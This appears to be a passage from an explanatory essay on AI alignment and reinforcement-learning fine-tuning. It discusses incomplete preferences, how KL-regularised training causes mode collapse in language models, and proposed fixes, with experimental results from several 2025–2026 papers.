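*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to the maximiser's premise that expected utility theory is the standard any sufficiently advanced AI system must meet. A system could instead work as a tool with locally coherent preferences that no utility function represents. The paper proposes holding such a system to norms specific to its task, context or role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant.

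No utility function can represent incomplete preferences. A user may have no preference between a brief answer and a thorough one, and still have none after the brief one is slightly improved. If the two had been tied in utility, the improvement would have broken the tie. A labeler who has to pick one may choose each about half the time, and a reward model would then assign them nearly equal utility. Forced comparisons therefore don't distinguish a tie from a refusal to rank.

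This objection weakens the case for the utility maximiser, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the reward-tilted policy, which depends even more on numerical utilities. If several answers are acceptable and none is better than the others, a system may return the same one every time or vary among them. The norms of a role might still call for variety from a brainstorming partner and consistency from a pharmacist.

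### Does training reduce variety?

Researchers call the loss of variety mode collapse, but they disagree about what causes it and what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents it because the optimum gives every response some probability. The optimum does, but this guarantees very little variety because the probability can be tiny. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect of β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, it becomes about 10^43 times as probable as the other.

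By their stricter standard, a policy is varied only if all high-reward responses have high probability. The tilt fails this test in the earlier example of two equally rewarded proofs, where the elementary proof stays four times as common as the geometric one. To equalise such probabilities, GX-Chen and colleagues add β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)) to the reward of each good response y, where z is the good response that the reference produces most often. The geometric proof gets a bonus of β log 4, which makes the two proofs equally probable.

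In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. With an ordinary KL penalty, across a range of penalty weights, all runs but one collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With the adjusted reward, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. Because both answers earned the same reward, the exact tilt would have preserved the base model's odds, so it could not have made 2 the more common answer, as happened in some runs. Some of the collapse must therefore have come from the training process.

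Their test on creative requests gave a less dramatic result. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and scored its answers with a different one. RLOO is another policy-gradient method. The last column counts distinct kinds of answer.

| Training | Second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
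| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Adjusted reward, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Adjusted reward, KL order swapped | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training made answers less varied in meaning but more varied in wording. The number of distinct answers fell slightly, but the drop was well within the margin of error. The adjusted reward produced more distinct answers and a higher score, but did not restore variety of meaning. In a drug-discovery task, it also raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules, from 6,569 to 6,834 in one setting, but the molecules were no more structurally varied. These results suggest that the loss of variety from training depends heavily on the task and on how variety is measured.

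*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces the problem to the dynamics of training without a penalty. Each outcome's weight in the update is its probability times its advantage, so an answer that is already common gains faster than an equally good rare one. The two proofs start with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02. The paper's idealised equations imply that the elementary proof's lead grows from 4 to 1 to about 27 to 1 by the time 90% of attempts are correct, and to 88 to 1 at 99%. The paper calls collapse inevitable, but exact optimisation at any positive β would bring the ratio back to 4 to 1. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that the reward increasingly dominates the gradient as β shrinks, and that at zero nothing preserves variety.

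*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* remedies the collapse by dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the probabilities proportional to reward. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version found them all and reduced the distance from the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Making probabilities proportional to reward also requires rewards with a meaningful zero, which comparisons don't provide. With utilities 0, 1 and 2, the working fix in the crash example gets two-thirds of the probability, but adding 1 to every utility reduces its share to a half.

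A training signal can also reduce variety when a KL penalty is present. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is shown a correct solution. The copy gives higher probability to answers that resemble that solution, which is usually of the common type. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations are elementary proofs, and seeing a proof triples the probability of its own type while leaving the other type unchanged. With no extra penalty, the paper's formula then raises the ratio of elementary proofs to the other type from 4:1 to 7.7:1.

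The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several valid routes, some shorter and easier than others, and included a KL penalty in every method. Self-distillation roughly matched or beat GRPO at finding a correct path on the first attempt, but further attempts rarely solved new problems. It also explored the fewest kinds of route, and it failed completely on graphs with a link cut on some routes. This is good evidence that losing variety can do practical harm that first-attempt accuracy does not show, although it comes from one small model and an artificial task.

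In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that variety helps training find better solutions. They added a term to GRPO that pulls the model's relative probabilities for a group of sampled solutions towards exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α is a constant. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% for problems given as text and from 38.4% to 43.1% for problems given as images. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0%.

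Li and colleagues blame the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. They argue that the usual order makes a policy settle on one good solution, while the opposite order makes it cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this common view, arguing that a sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same target with either order, so the outcome depends on the target. The experiment cannot resolve the disagreement, because the added term leaves out the reference policy and so also changes the target.
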